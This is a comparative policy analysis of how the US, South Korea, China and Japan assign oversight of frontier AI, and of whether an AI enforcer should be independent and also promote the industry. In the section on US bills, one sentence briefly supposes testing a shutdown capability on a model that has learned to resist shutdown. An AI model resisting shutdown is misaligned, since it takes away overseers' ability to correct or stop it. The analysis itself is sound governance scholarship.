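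Congress has been reluctant to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a shorter moratorium of three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft covers state laws on AI development, so it would presumably suspend most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

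A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would hurt American innovation, and that the most restrictive states should not decide national policy. The concern about conflict is reasonable in principle but weaker for the California and New York laws, because New York copied so much from California. Their reporting deadlines differ, but a company could meet both by reporting within 72 hours. The disagreement is mainly about whether such duties should exist.

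If the federal government created an equivalent or stricter duty to report incidents, California and New York could accept compliance with it in place of their own reporting rules, although New York would still require a copy of each report. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the Pentagon could agree to secrecy terms that prevented a company from reporting some incidents to California.

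### Proposals for a federal enforcer

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He had met the leaders of the largest American AI companies beforehand (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The task force will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

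Clayton previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, but his current job is to coordinate intelligence agencies and gives him no authority to regulate AI companies. The task force could recommend rules or help agencies share information about threats, but it could not fine a developer unless Congress created that power.

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). None of the bills below had become law by early December 2026.

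In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, made the clearest proposal for a federal enforcer. Their bill would have the Department of Energy, which already runs laboratories that handle nuclear secrets, set up a compulsory evaluation programme for advanced AI. The programme would fill the testing gap in the state laws.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft, called the Great American AI Act, would require the leading developers to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours despite Trahan's involvement, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call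 quotes a safety group that considers its protections too weak.

Two other proposals date from July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes H.R. 9925 as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. The other, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or switch off their systems. Someone would still have to test that ability, ideally on a model that had learned to resist shutdown.

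Twice-yearly audits could reveal more than either state's current system if the auditors could test models and challenge the company's conclusions. The timing of a freeze on state laws would also matter a great deal. The EU's AI Office took about two years to grow to 140 people. If a new federal body grew at the same speed, and Congress suspended state laws for three years from the day it was created, most of the freeze would pass before the body was fully staffed.

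## How do South Korea, China and Japan place the work inside government?

South Korea gives the work to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also promotes the country's AI industry. In China, an internet regulator that is also a Communist Party office leads the work, and companies need its clearance before they offer most chatbots to the public. Japan has put its prime minister in charge of AI strategy, but its AI law contains no fines. Of the three lead bodies, only China's routinely decides whether a product can launch.

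### South Korea's ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers national strategy, support for industry and regulation in one statute. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, an American think tank, praises the law's support for data and AI adoption but calls some of the duties it imposes blunt, including those that depend on a compute threshold.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. The ministry was formed through mergers of a science ministry and a communications ministry, which began as a postal agency and later regulated telecoms. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026), a law professor at Seoul National University, writes that AI policy went to the telecoms side. Park argues that the ministry chose a law covering every industry partly to gain authority over AI before rival agencies did. Park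 is not neutral, having advised the ministry against copying the EU and later worked with the presidential council that wants the Act changed.

The ministry can investigate a company, inspect its offices and records, and order it to stop or correct a violation. It can also fine the company up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is one-fiftieth of the maximum for a single violation in California.

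Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine:

- failing to tell users in advance that a product uses generative or "high-impact" AI (the law's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices)
- failing to appoint a local representative when the law requires one
- ignoring an order from the ministry to stop or correct a violation

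The ministry can fine a developer for breaking the safety rules for the most powerful models only if it first finds the violation and orders a correction, and the developer then ignores the order.

### The Korean safety duties

Developers of the most powerful AI systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the minister the results of this work. These duties apply only if a system meets three conditions:

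- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- its risks could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights

The compute threshold matches California's. A developer whose system passes it can still argue that the system does not meet the third condition.

When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the threshold, and outside observers estimated that only a few American models had. The safety duties therefore fall mainly on foreign companies. Park notes that the South Korean government considers the views of American technology companies carefully because of its alliance with the United States and possible trade disputes.

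A foreign company must appoint a representative in South Korea if it meets any of several conditions, such as having an average of one million daily users there at the end of the previous year or AI revenue of at least 10 billion won. This gives officials a local contact, but the people who can explain how the company tested its model will usually be abroad.

Suppose an American developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a chatbot that clearly met the other two conditions, but sent the ministry no safety results. The ministry could order the company to submit them. If the company refused, the fine would be less than many AI engineers earn in a month. The company might still obey, because it could lose Korean customers, especially public bodies, if it openly defied the government.

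### The grace period

The ministry is not yet using most of these powers. It is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration, the US Commerce Department's export agency. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, writes that corrective orders are also on hold. The grace period will run until at least January 2027.

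In April 2025, one of the few former scientists on the parliamentary committee that oversees the ministry proposed a bill to postpone the Act's enforcement by three years, but the committee did not support it. The grace period gives companies much of the same relief without a vote, and the ministry can extend it.

Most of what outsiders know about how the law works in practice comes from companies' questions. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 were about transparency, such as how to label AI-generated content, and 117 were about whether a product counted as high-impact. A law professor told the newspaper that the test for high-impact AI was too open to interpretation and that the government should clarify it in binding law. The ministry runs the desk through the Korea Software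 Industry Association, a trade body, so companies may feel more comfortable asking it for help than asking an investigator.

These figures show that companies mainly struggle with the everyday rules, which affect far more of them than the safety duties do. The figures provide little evidence about frontier-risk work.

### How the ministry narrowed the law

The Korean ministry also reduced the law's reach through its own decree and guidelines. If a company buys an AI tool to choose between job applicants, the company has duties towards the applicants under the EU's AI Act. The Korean guidelines treat the company as a "user", whom the tool's developer and seller must protect, and most of the Korean law's protections do not extend to the applicants.

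Park argues that this reflects the habits of a telecoms regulator, which protects customers from powerful network operators. The comparison is persuasive for the hiring tool, because an employer can negotiate a contract with its supplier and a rejected applicant cannot. But the ministry also had a practical reason, since companies in every industry use AI and including them all would have created a huge number of new cases.

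The ministry narrowed the high-impact category too, mostly excluding systems where a person makes the final decision. In January 2026 it said few products other than highly automated self-driving cars would currently qualify. As a result, much of the law is aimed at future products.

### The presidential council and the AI Safety Institute

South Korea's President chairs the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which sets direction across government. It was called the National AI Committee until an amendment renamed it and widened its membership and mandate, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The amendment took effect in January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* interprets the new name as a sign of a shift from oversight to economic growth.

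The council's name is weak evidence for this reading, but its plans also support it. In February 2026 the council and the ministry published a three-year plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Reforming AI regulation is one of the plan's twelve areas of work, alongside computing infrastructure, talent, defence and culture.

The council influences enforcement by telling the ministry how to change the rules. In the plan, it instructed the ministry to correct what it saw as structural flaws in the AI Basic Act. At a meeting on 6 November 2026, led by its full-time vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, the council also decided that the government should amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and national security, which the Act excludes, will get separate legislation.

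The AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, does the technical work of researching risks and developing ways to evaluate models. It is part of a government-funded electronics research institute, and the Act gives it a legal basis. The ministry asked it to draft the guideline on the safety duties, so the people who study severe risks helped to decide what companies should do about them. The institute cannot fine developers or give them orders, so the ministry would have to act if the institute's evaluators found a dangerous ability.

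The minister answers for this work to the National Assembly, whose science committee also covers broadcasting. Broadcasting is one of the most bitterly contested subjects in Korean politics, and it influences who joins the committee. Park notes that in 2024 eleven of its twenty members were former journalists and only three had a background in science or technology. A detailed question about how the ministry judges a safety report could easily be overlooked.

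### China's internet regulator

China's main rules for chatbots and other generative AI are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. The heads of seven bodies signed them. The Cyberspace Administration is listed first, and the others are the economic planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries for education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security.

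In China, each body supervises generative AI within its own field. For instance, the police investigate crimes committed with AI, and the industry ministry works with technology and telecoms companies. The Cyberspace Administration leads because the rules are mainly about the content these services provide to the public.

The rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They do not cover a company that uses a model only for its own research, so authorities would have to handle a dangerous incident during internal testing under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity. European lawyers are debating a similar limit in the AI Act.

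The April 2023 draft required every provider to apply for a security assessment before launching a public service. The final version requires this only of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). Officials interpret the phrase broadly, and a popular general-purpose chatbot would almost certainly qualify.

### Filing a model in China

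On paper, providers file information with the regulator. In practice, filing a large model works more like applying for a licence, because the provider normally waits for clearance before launching. The usual steps are:

1. The provider assesses its own model, or pays someone else to do it. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
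2. The provider sends an application to the cyberspace office in its province. This includes the safety assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model themselves. They may send the provider back to fix problems.
4. The provincial office passes the application to the national Cyberspace Administration for review.
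5. If the national office is satisfied, it gives the model a filing number and adds it to a public list. The provider can then launch the service and must display the number.

The provider must also file its algorithm in a separate online register, normally within ten working days of launch. This filing describes how the algorithm works and what it is for.

A company that builds a product on a model already filed through this process can usually complete a shorter registration with its local office. For example, if a travel company adds a filed chatbot model to its booking app, officials do not have to test the whole model again.

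The test questions cover subjects such as political content, discrimination, commercial secrets and personal rights. A model could answer almost all of them acceptably and still be able to help a skilled attacker break into a bank. The process is therefore much better at checking a chatbot's answers to ordinary users than at finding severe risks.

By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed China's main filing, so China is clearly using its system, and on a much larger scale than any other government in this comparison. But the Cyberspace Administration does not normally publish rejected applications or test results, so outsiders cannot tell how often it refuses a model or what it asks companies to change.

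Officials can also inspect a service after launch and ask how the company trained it. If the company breaks the rules, they can issue a warning, order it to fix the problem or suspend the service. Other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, allow fines. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have it blocked in China.

### Party and state in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China is one organisation with two names. As a state agency, it issues regulations and supervises companies. It is also the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. It publishes its generative AI rules on a website that carries the party office's name.

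The same staff can therefore turn a party decision into a binding rule without persuading a separate ministry. Zhuang Rongwen, who signed the 2023 rules as the agency's director, was also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. This overlap helps explain why the filing process focuses on content.

The Interim Measures also encourage innovation in generative AI, but industrial support mostly comes from other bodies, including the planning commission and the ministries for science and industry. These bodies also signed the rules, which gave them a chance to argue for lighter duties. The security assessment changed between the draft and the final version, which is consistent with such pressure, but the public texts do not show who asked for the change.

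The Interim Measures make no single body responsible for severe risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. In September 2025 a group of experts under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance published a voluntary safety framework that covers both. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together leading universities and research institutes. It acts as China's counterpart to foreign testing institutes but cannot order a company to change a model.

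### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's law is much closer to an industrial strategy than to the EU's AI Act. Parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Park calls it "soft law" because it relies on government guidance and cooperation instead of penalties.

The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters in the Cabinet. The prime minister leads it, every other minister is a member, and the Cabinet Office supports it. The headquarters coordinates the ministries' work and prepares a basic plan for AI. The Cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025.

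Japan's ministries keep their existing responsibilities. The economy ministry and the communications ministry wrote the main guidelines for businesses that develop or use AI, and the culture agency handles copyright. The Personal Information Protection Commission enforces privacy law, and in June 2023 it warned OpenAI about how the company collected sensitive data.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024, before the Act. It is based at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, and several other ministries and agencies take part. It publishes guidance on evaluating AI and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies do not have to submit their models to it.

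### What Japan can do without fines

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, the government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance or advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. The government could publish its findings, which might worry a company that sells to Japanese banks or public bodies.

In January 2026, in response to the scandal over sexual images made with Grok, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards. The minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said the government would consider every option, including legal action, if the problem continued.

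A request is quick and does not require officials to prove a violation. It works best when a company wants to keep good relations with the government. It gives Japan much less influence over a company with few Japanese customers, or one that believes a safety measure would make its product less competitive.

Other laws still apply when AI causes particular kinds of harm. The police can investigate fraud, a copyright owner can sue, and the privacy regulator can issue orders and seek penalties. None of these laws gives officials a general right to test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities.

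### Comparing the three

The table compares the main laws and bodies. It leaves out powers under general criminal or security law, which could matter in an emergency.

| | South Korea | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model? | The ministry can order a company to stop a violation | The Cyberspace Administration can withhold clearance or suspend a public service | Nobody has this power under the AI Promotion Act |
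| Who tests it? | Mainly the developer; the AI Safety Institute develops methods | The provider first, then cyberspace officials | Mainly the developer; the AI Safety Institute publishes guidance |
| Who answers politically? | The minister, to the National Assembly; the President chairs the council | The Cyberspace Administration, to the party leadership and the central government | The prime minister and other ministers, to parliament |
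| Does the lead body promote AI? | Yes | To a limited extent; its main concern is online information | Yes, this is its main purpose |

The three governments differ even more in their power to stop a model than the table shows. If a chatbot on sale in all three countries turned out to give expert help with a biological weapon, China's Cyberspace Administration could suspend it quickly, because its rules ban content that endangers national security. South Korea's ministry would first have to show that the developer had broken the AI Basic Act. If the developer had assessed the risk properly and reported it, there might be no violation. Japan's government would have to find another law that applied or ask the developer to withdraw the chatbot.

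None of the three countries has a specialist body with the legal right to demand access to an unreleased model and test it for severe risks. Chinese officials test models before launch, but mainly for problems other than severe risks. The Korean and Japanese institutes study severe risks but depend on companies to cooperate, as the British and American institutes do.

Political responsibility is clearest in Japan, where the prime minister leads the headquarters and can be questioned about it in parliament. In South Korea, it might be unclear who is to blame for weak enforcement, because the ministry applies the rules but the council tells it to change them. In China, the body in charge is easy to identify but hard to challenge, because it also serves the party leadership and publishes little about individual decisions.

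## Should the enforcer be independent, and should it also promote AI?

An AI enforcer needs protection from political pressure when it decides individual cases, but a separate agency is only one way to provide it. EU law limits how much judgement an agency may exercise, and in the United States the president can probably now dismiss the heads of most federal bodies that enforce rules. Having the enforcer also promote AI raises a different problem. Older regulators that combined enforcement with other work performed worse than average, but splitting them did not reliably help.

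### The arguments about independence

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it lacks the protection from political instructions that an independent agency has. Commissioners are barred from taking instructions from national governments, but they are politicians, and they vote on trade policy as well as fines.

Trade is probably the most immediate source of pressure, since most leading AI developers are American. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly postponed a fine on Google's advertising business after the trade commissioner objected, while the EU was waiting for the US to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and President Trump threatened to retaliate. Trade delayed that decision without changing it, but a delay matters more if the product is a dangerous model.

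Companies lobby independent agencies too, but a company unhappy with the investigators in a government department can appeal to the minister above them. Independence also helps a case continue after an election, which matters because a large investigation can easily take two years.

The US Supreme Court debated the same question in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about whether a president can freely dismiss the heads of a regulator. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that long, secure terms let officials develop expertise and apply the law impartially, and that without them a president could use an agency to punish enemies and reward allies. Chief Justice John Roberts replied for the majority that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly, and that agencies protected from the president often take direction from Congress instead.

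Roberts's point about blame is somewhat persuasive for AI. Withdrawing a chatbot that millions of people use at work would be a political decision as well as a technical one, and an elected government would have to deal with the consequences. The point is less persuasive for a fine over missing documents, which should be decided on the facts and the law.

It is unclear whether an independent agency would be faster than the Commission. Its head could decide a case without waiting for 27 commissioners, but creating an agency takes years. The Commission proposed an EU anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, and that authority will not directly supervise any banks until 2028.

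A government department may also find it easier to get secret information, such as which foreign groups are trying to steal a model, because intelligence agencies tend to share it with people they already work with. But security clearances and secure offices can mostly solve this problem for an independent regulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent commission, has handled classified material for decades.

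### What EU law lets an agency decide

The main legal limit on EU agencies comes from a 1958 dispute about scrap metal. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, charged steelmakers a levy to keep down the price of imported scrap. Its executive, the High Authority, handed the running of the scheme to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. An Italian steel company, Meroni, challenged its bill and won.

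The Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers to another body if it supervised their use. It could not delegate wide discretion to make policy choices, because that would move responsibility to a body the treaty had not chosen. Lawyers call this the Meroni doctrine, and the EU's institutions still take it into account whenever they design an agency.

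The Court applied the doctrine more flexibly in January 2014. The case concerned short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. An EU regulation allowed an agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to restrict short selling in an emergency. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion.

The Court disagreed because the regulation tightly limited the power. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or financial stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, and its measures were temporary. An EU agency can therefore make difficult judgements and bind private companies if the law sets precise conditions and a court can check them.

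Some duties in the AI Act would pass this test easily. An agency could decide whether a company had published a summary of its training data or reported an incident on time. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk fits less easily, because the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. An agency that ordered a company to withdraw a model under that duty would be making something close to a policy choice.

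The EU has two established ways around the problem. One is to pass a law that removes the agency's discretion. When ESMA fines a credit rating agency, for instance, it works from a list of infringements, a range of basic amounts and fixed adjustments for aggravating or mitigating facts. The other is to have the Commission approve the agency's most sensitive decisions, as it does when the Single Resolution Board plans how to wind up a failing bank. Under the second approach, an AI agency would investigate independently, but politicians in the Commission would still decide whether to take a model off the market.

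In its June 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed setting up an AI Office as an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The office would mainly have advised and coordinated, while national authorities imposed the fines. The final Act instead gave the Commission much stronger powers over models. Some academics and politicians have since suggested a single digital enforcement agency that would also apply the EU's laws on online platforms.

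A digital agency of this kind could reduce the overlap between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and commissioners negotiating over tariffs would have less influence on its investigations. But moving the AI Office's small technical staff to a new organisation while the Office is handling its first cases would be disruptive. The Commission's 2029 review of the Act may be a better time to decide, when there should be some finished cases to learn from.

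### How American law changed

American law used to offer stronger protection from dismissal. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 with five commissioners who served seven-year terms. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a standard known as removal "for cause".

In 1926, in *Myers v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and described the removal power broadly. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it ruled that President Franklin Roosevelt could not dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive's. Congress relied on this ruling when it created dozens of other commissions.

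The Supreme Court later undermined that reasoning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court had begun to question whether the FTC was really non-executive by 1988, and from 2010 it repeatedly refused to extend *Humphrey's* to new situations.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. It held that writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them are all executive work, so the president must be able to dismiss the people in charge.

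The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is an exception because of its particular history. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep an injunction that stops Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, while her lawsuit continues. As Ballotpedia notes, the Court did not decide whether he can eventually remove her for cause.

*Slaughter* formally concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. Sotomayor lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the affected bodies. If Congress created a federal AI commission with power to fine developers, a president could presumably dismiss its members over a single case.

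Congress could still make political interference harder by requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present for a decision, or a majority large enough to need votes from both parties. These rules could stop a president from using the commission against a company, but they wouldn't help if the president wanted the commission to do nothing.

The ruling also leaves room for independent bodies that have no executive power, so American law may allow more independence for testing AI than for enforcing the rules. Congress could probably protect the head of a testing institute from dismissal by the president if the institute only evaluated models and reported the results to Congress. That protection would become doubtful if the institute could order a company to hand over a model.

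The White House has less influence over state enforcement of frontier AI laws. Voters elect the attorneys general of California and New York, so these officials do not depend on the president for their jobs, but they do have to think about re-election and campaign donors.

Legal protection was never complete. Sotomayor pointed out that the FTC's priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next even while *Humphrey's* was still law. The president could choose the agency's chair and influence its budget. An AI enforcer with secure leaders but no reliable funding would have similar difficulties.

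### Regulators that also promote

A body has a dual mandate if it must both promote an industry and police it. South Korea's science ministry has one, and so does the AI Office, where most units promote or apply AI. Officials in such a body may be lenient with companies whose success they are supposed to encourage.

The classic example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which after 1954 had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and also make sure the plants were safe. During the 1960s and early 1970s, critics increasingly argued that its safety rules could neither prevent a serious accident nor limit the damage.

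Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

The split didn't immediately change how the safety staff worked. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old agency's promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, which had inherited many of the old agency's staff and habits. The inquiry also recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single head inside the executive branch, because it thought the commission managed its work badly. The nuclear case therefore complicates the argument for giving a regulator both a single mission and an independent commission.

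More recently, critics have accused the nuclear regulator of the opposite fault, blocking useful reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and to consider the benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. A president can apparently restore part of a promotional goal that Congress removed half a century earlier.

Japan repeated the American experience much later. Its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the government decided to move safety regulation to the environment ministry.

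### The offshore oil regulator

The Minerals Management Service, created in 1982, was part of the US Department of the Interior. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated the safety of drilling. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

About a month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the agency because, he said, it had "three distinct and conflicting missions" (The Regulatory Review, *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, 2011). Revenue collection moved to a separate office that October, and a year later leasing and safety went to two different bureaus.

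The government also introduced stricter rules on well control, stronger standards for the equipment that seals a leaking well, and more inspections. Any improvement in safety since then could have come from these changes rather than the new structure.

On 10 July 2026 the Trump administration reunited leasing and safety in one bureau. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that created the bureau, argues that the disaster resulted mainly from companies' operational failures, not from how the old agency was organised. It adds that two bureaus needed duplicate managers and computer systems although they already shared offices in several cities. Revenue collection stays separate to avoid a conflict of interest.

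The department's explanation of the disaster does not settle whether safety oversight should be separate, because a regulator exists partly to catch companies' mistakes. E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that a presidential commission and the department's own reviews had recommended separating safety oversight. Former investigators have also warned that the merger could weaken that oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

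Along with the merger, the administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20 percent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, a news report republished by Rep. Huffman's office. If safety gets worse, it may be impossible to tell whether the merger or the loss of inspectors was responsible.

### Why agencies neglect some of their goals

Drawing on research from economics and political science, Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more easily measured ones. This can happen even if staff work hard and no company has undue influence over them.

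His main case study is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and protect wildlife. The health of an ecosystem is harder to measure than timber sales, and the agency's foresters had little professional interest in developing ways to measure it. The Forest Service therefore kept favouring timber even after Congress told it to give weight to other goals.

The theory fits AI well. An official can count the start-ups that received a grant, but not the cyberattacks that a safety review prevented. If strict enforcement seems to discourage investment, an office judged on both promoting AI and enforcing the rules will be tempted to enforce them less strictly.

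Biber discusses several remedies. The table adds possible AI equivalents, which are not his.

| Remedy | Biber's example | Possible equivalent for AI | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators take back the decision | Congress decides which federal land to protect as wilderness | Parliament and the Council set the compute threshold themselves | Uses a lot of legislators' time |
| Split the agency | Atomic Energy Commission | Move the promotional units out of the AI Office | Related tasks still need coordination |
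| Make the agency study the neglected goal | Environmental impact statements | Require a safety review before funding an AI project | Staff may resist or treat it as paperwork |
| Let another body comment | Agencies comment on each other's plans | The Scientific Panel's alerts about dangerous models | The agency can ignore the comments |
| Let another body block a decision | Wildlife officials check that projects will not wipe out endangered species | A safety body must agree before the Office closes a case | Delay and lawsuits |

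Economists and political scientists most often suggest splitting the agency as a remedy, but Biber thinks this has limited use. He says it would be silly, for example, to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation in the same public forest. They would constantly get in each other's way, and the government would need another agency to coordinate them, which would then face all the old conflicts.

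### Do combined duties cause failure?

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, tested the common belief that regulators do worse if they also have other work. He took the White House budget office's ratings of more than 1,000 federal programmes under President George W. Bush and combined the scores for how well programmes met their goals into one score for each of 144 agencies.

The common belief was partly right. Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored almost 10 points lower on a 100-point scale, which is substantial given an average of about 55. The gap remained after Carrigan accounted for funding, political leanings and differences between departments.

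He then considered other explanations. Regulation might be harder to do well, but agencies that only regulated scored higher on average than agencies that did no regulation. Combining any two kinds of work might cause trouble, but for most other kinds he found no clear effect. Poor performance might lead politicians to reorganise an agency, but if they had already broken up the worst combined agencies, the remaining ones would look better as a result.

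The combined agencies did almost equally badly at their other work and at regulation, with average scores of about 49 and 48. This does not fit the usual explanation that promotion crowds out policing, which would predict good results in their other work. Staff surveys suggest that confusion was part of the problem, because employees of combined agencies found it harder to relate their work to the agency's goals. This confusion explained only some of the performance gap.

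Carrigan argues that combining duties can still be the better choice, because tasks may depend on each other even when their goals conflict. For example, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises large banks and sets interest rates, and its defenders say each job provides information useful for the other. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress left both jobs with the Federal Reserve but moved consumer protection to a new bureau. It also created the post of vice chair for supervision, so that one senior person would be responsible for supervision.

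This argument exposes a weakness in using the average scores to justify a split, because they compare combined agencies with agencies that do a single type of work, whose tasks may never have needed much coordination. If a government splits an agency whose tasks are closely linked, the two halves may do worse than agencies that were always separate. In Carrigan's mathematical model, combining tasks in one agency makes its goals less clear but coordination easier, and the better choice depends on which effect is larger.

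His study of the Minerals Management Service also challenges the idea that collecting revenue made the agency careless about safety. Carrigan looked at budgets, congressional hearings, where the staff worked and what the public wanted. He concludes that politics outside an agency can shape its priorities as much as conflicts inside it. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post from Middlebury College, similarly argues that the agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it issued drilling permits quickly. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same members.

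These findings also have limits. The ratings measured whether programmes met their stated goals, not whether they prevented disasters, and they favoured agencies with conservative political leanings. One case study cannot show that a different structure would have failed to prevent the oil spill. But Carrigan's evidence is enough to reject the simple claim that splitting a weak regulator will fix it.

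In a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan argues that combined duties are usually most harmful when they conflict over the same target, for example when an agency has to both support and restrain the same company.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

Carrigan's later finding suggests looking at whom the AI Office supports, not just how many of its units promote AI. Helping a hospital adopt AI creates little conflict for the people investigating OpenAI. Supporting a European developer such as Mistral creates more, because the Office has reasons both to help it grow and to check its models. If the Office treated Mistral leniently and American companies strictly, they could fairly complain of bias.

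The Office could reduce this conflict without a split. One option, based on the Federal Reserve's arrangement, is to appoint a deputy director responsible only for supervision, with a protected budget. The Office could also publish measures of its enforcement work, such as how many safety frameworks it had read and how quickly it followed up on incidents. These measures would be imperfect, but if Biber's theory is right, they would make enforcement harder to neglect.

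The nuclear split is a poor model for AI in one important respect, the supply of experts. The American government had developed nuclear technology itself, so the Atomic Energy Commission had plenty of experts to divide between two agencies. Most AI experts work at a few companies, and splitting the AI Office would not produce more of them.

A regulator may still depend on companies for expertise after it loses its duty to promote their industry. In 1996 Congress removed much of the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air travel, but the agency later let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator with no duty to promote AI could also miss dangers if it had to rely on developers' own tests.

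Oil drilling brings the government revenue directly, whereas the AI Office earns nothing when a company releases a model. Inspectors can also visit a rig that stays in one place for years, while an AI company may replace its model within months and keep most of the evidence in another country. Close contact with developers is therefore more valuable for AI regulators, and so are safeguards against becoming too friendly with them. Rules on staff moving between the regulator and industry may matter more than where the regulator sits within government.

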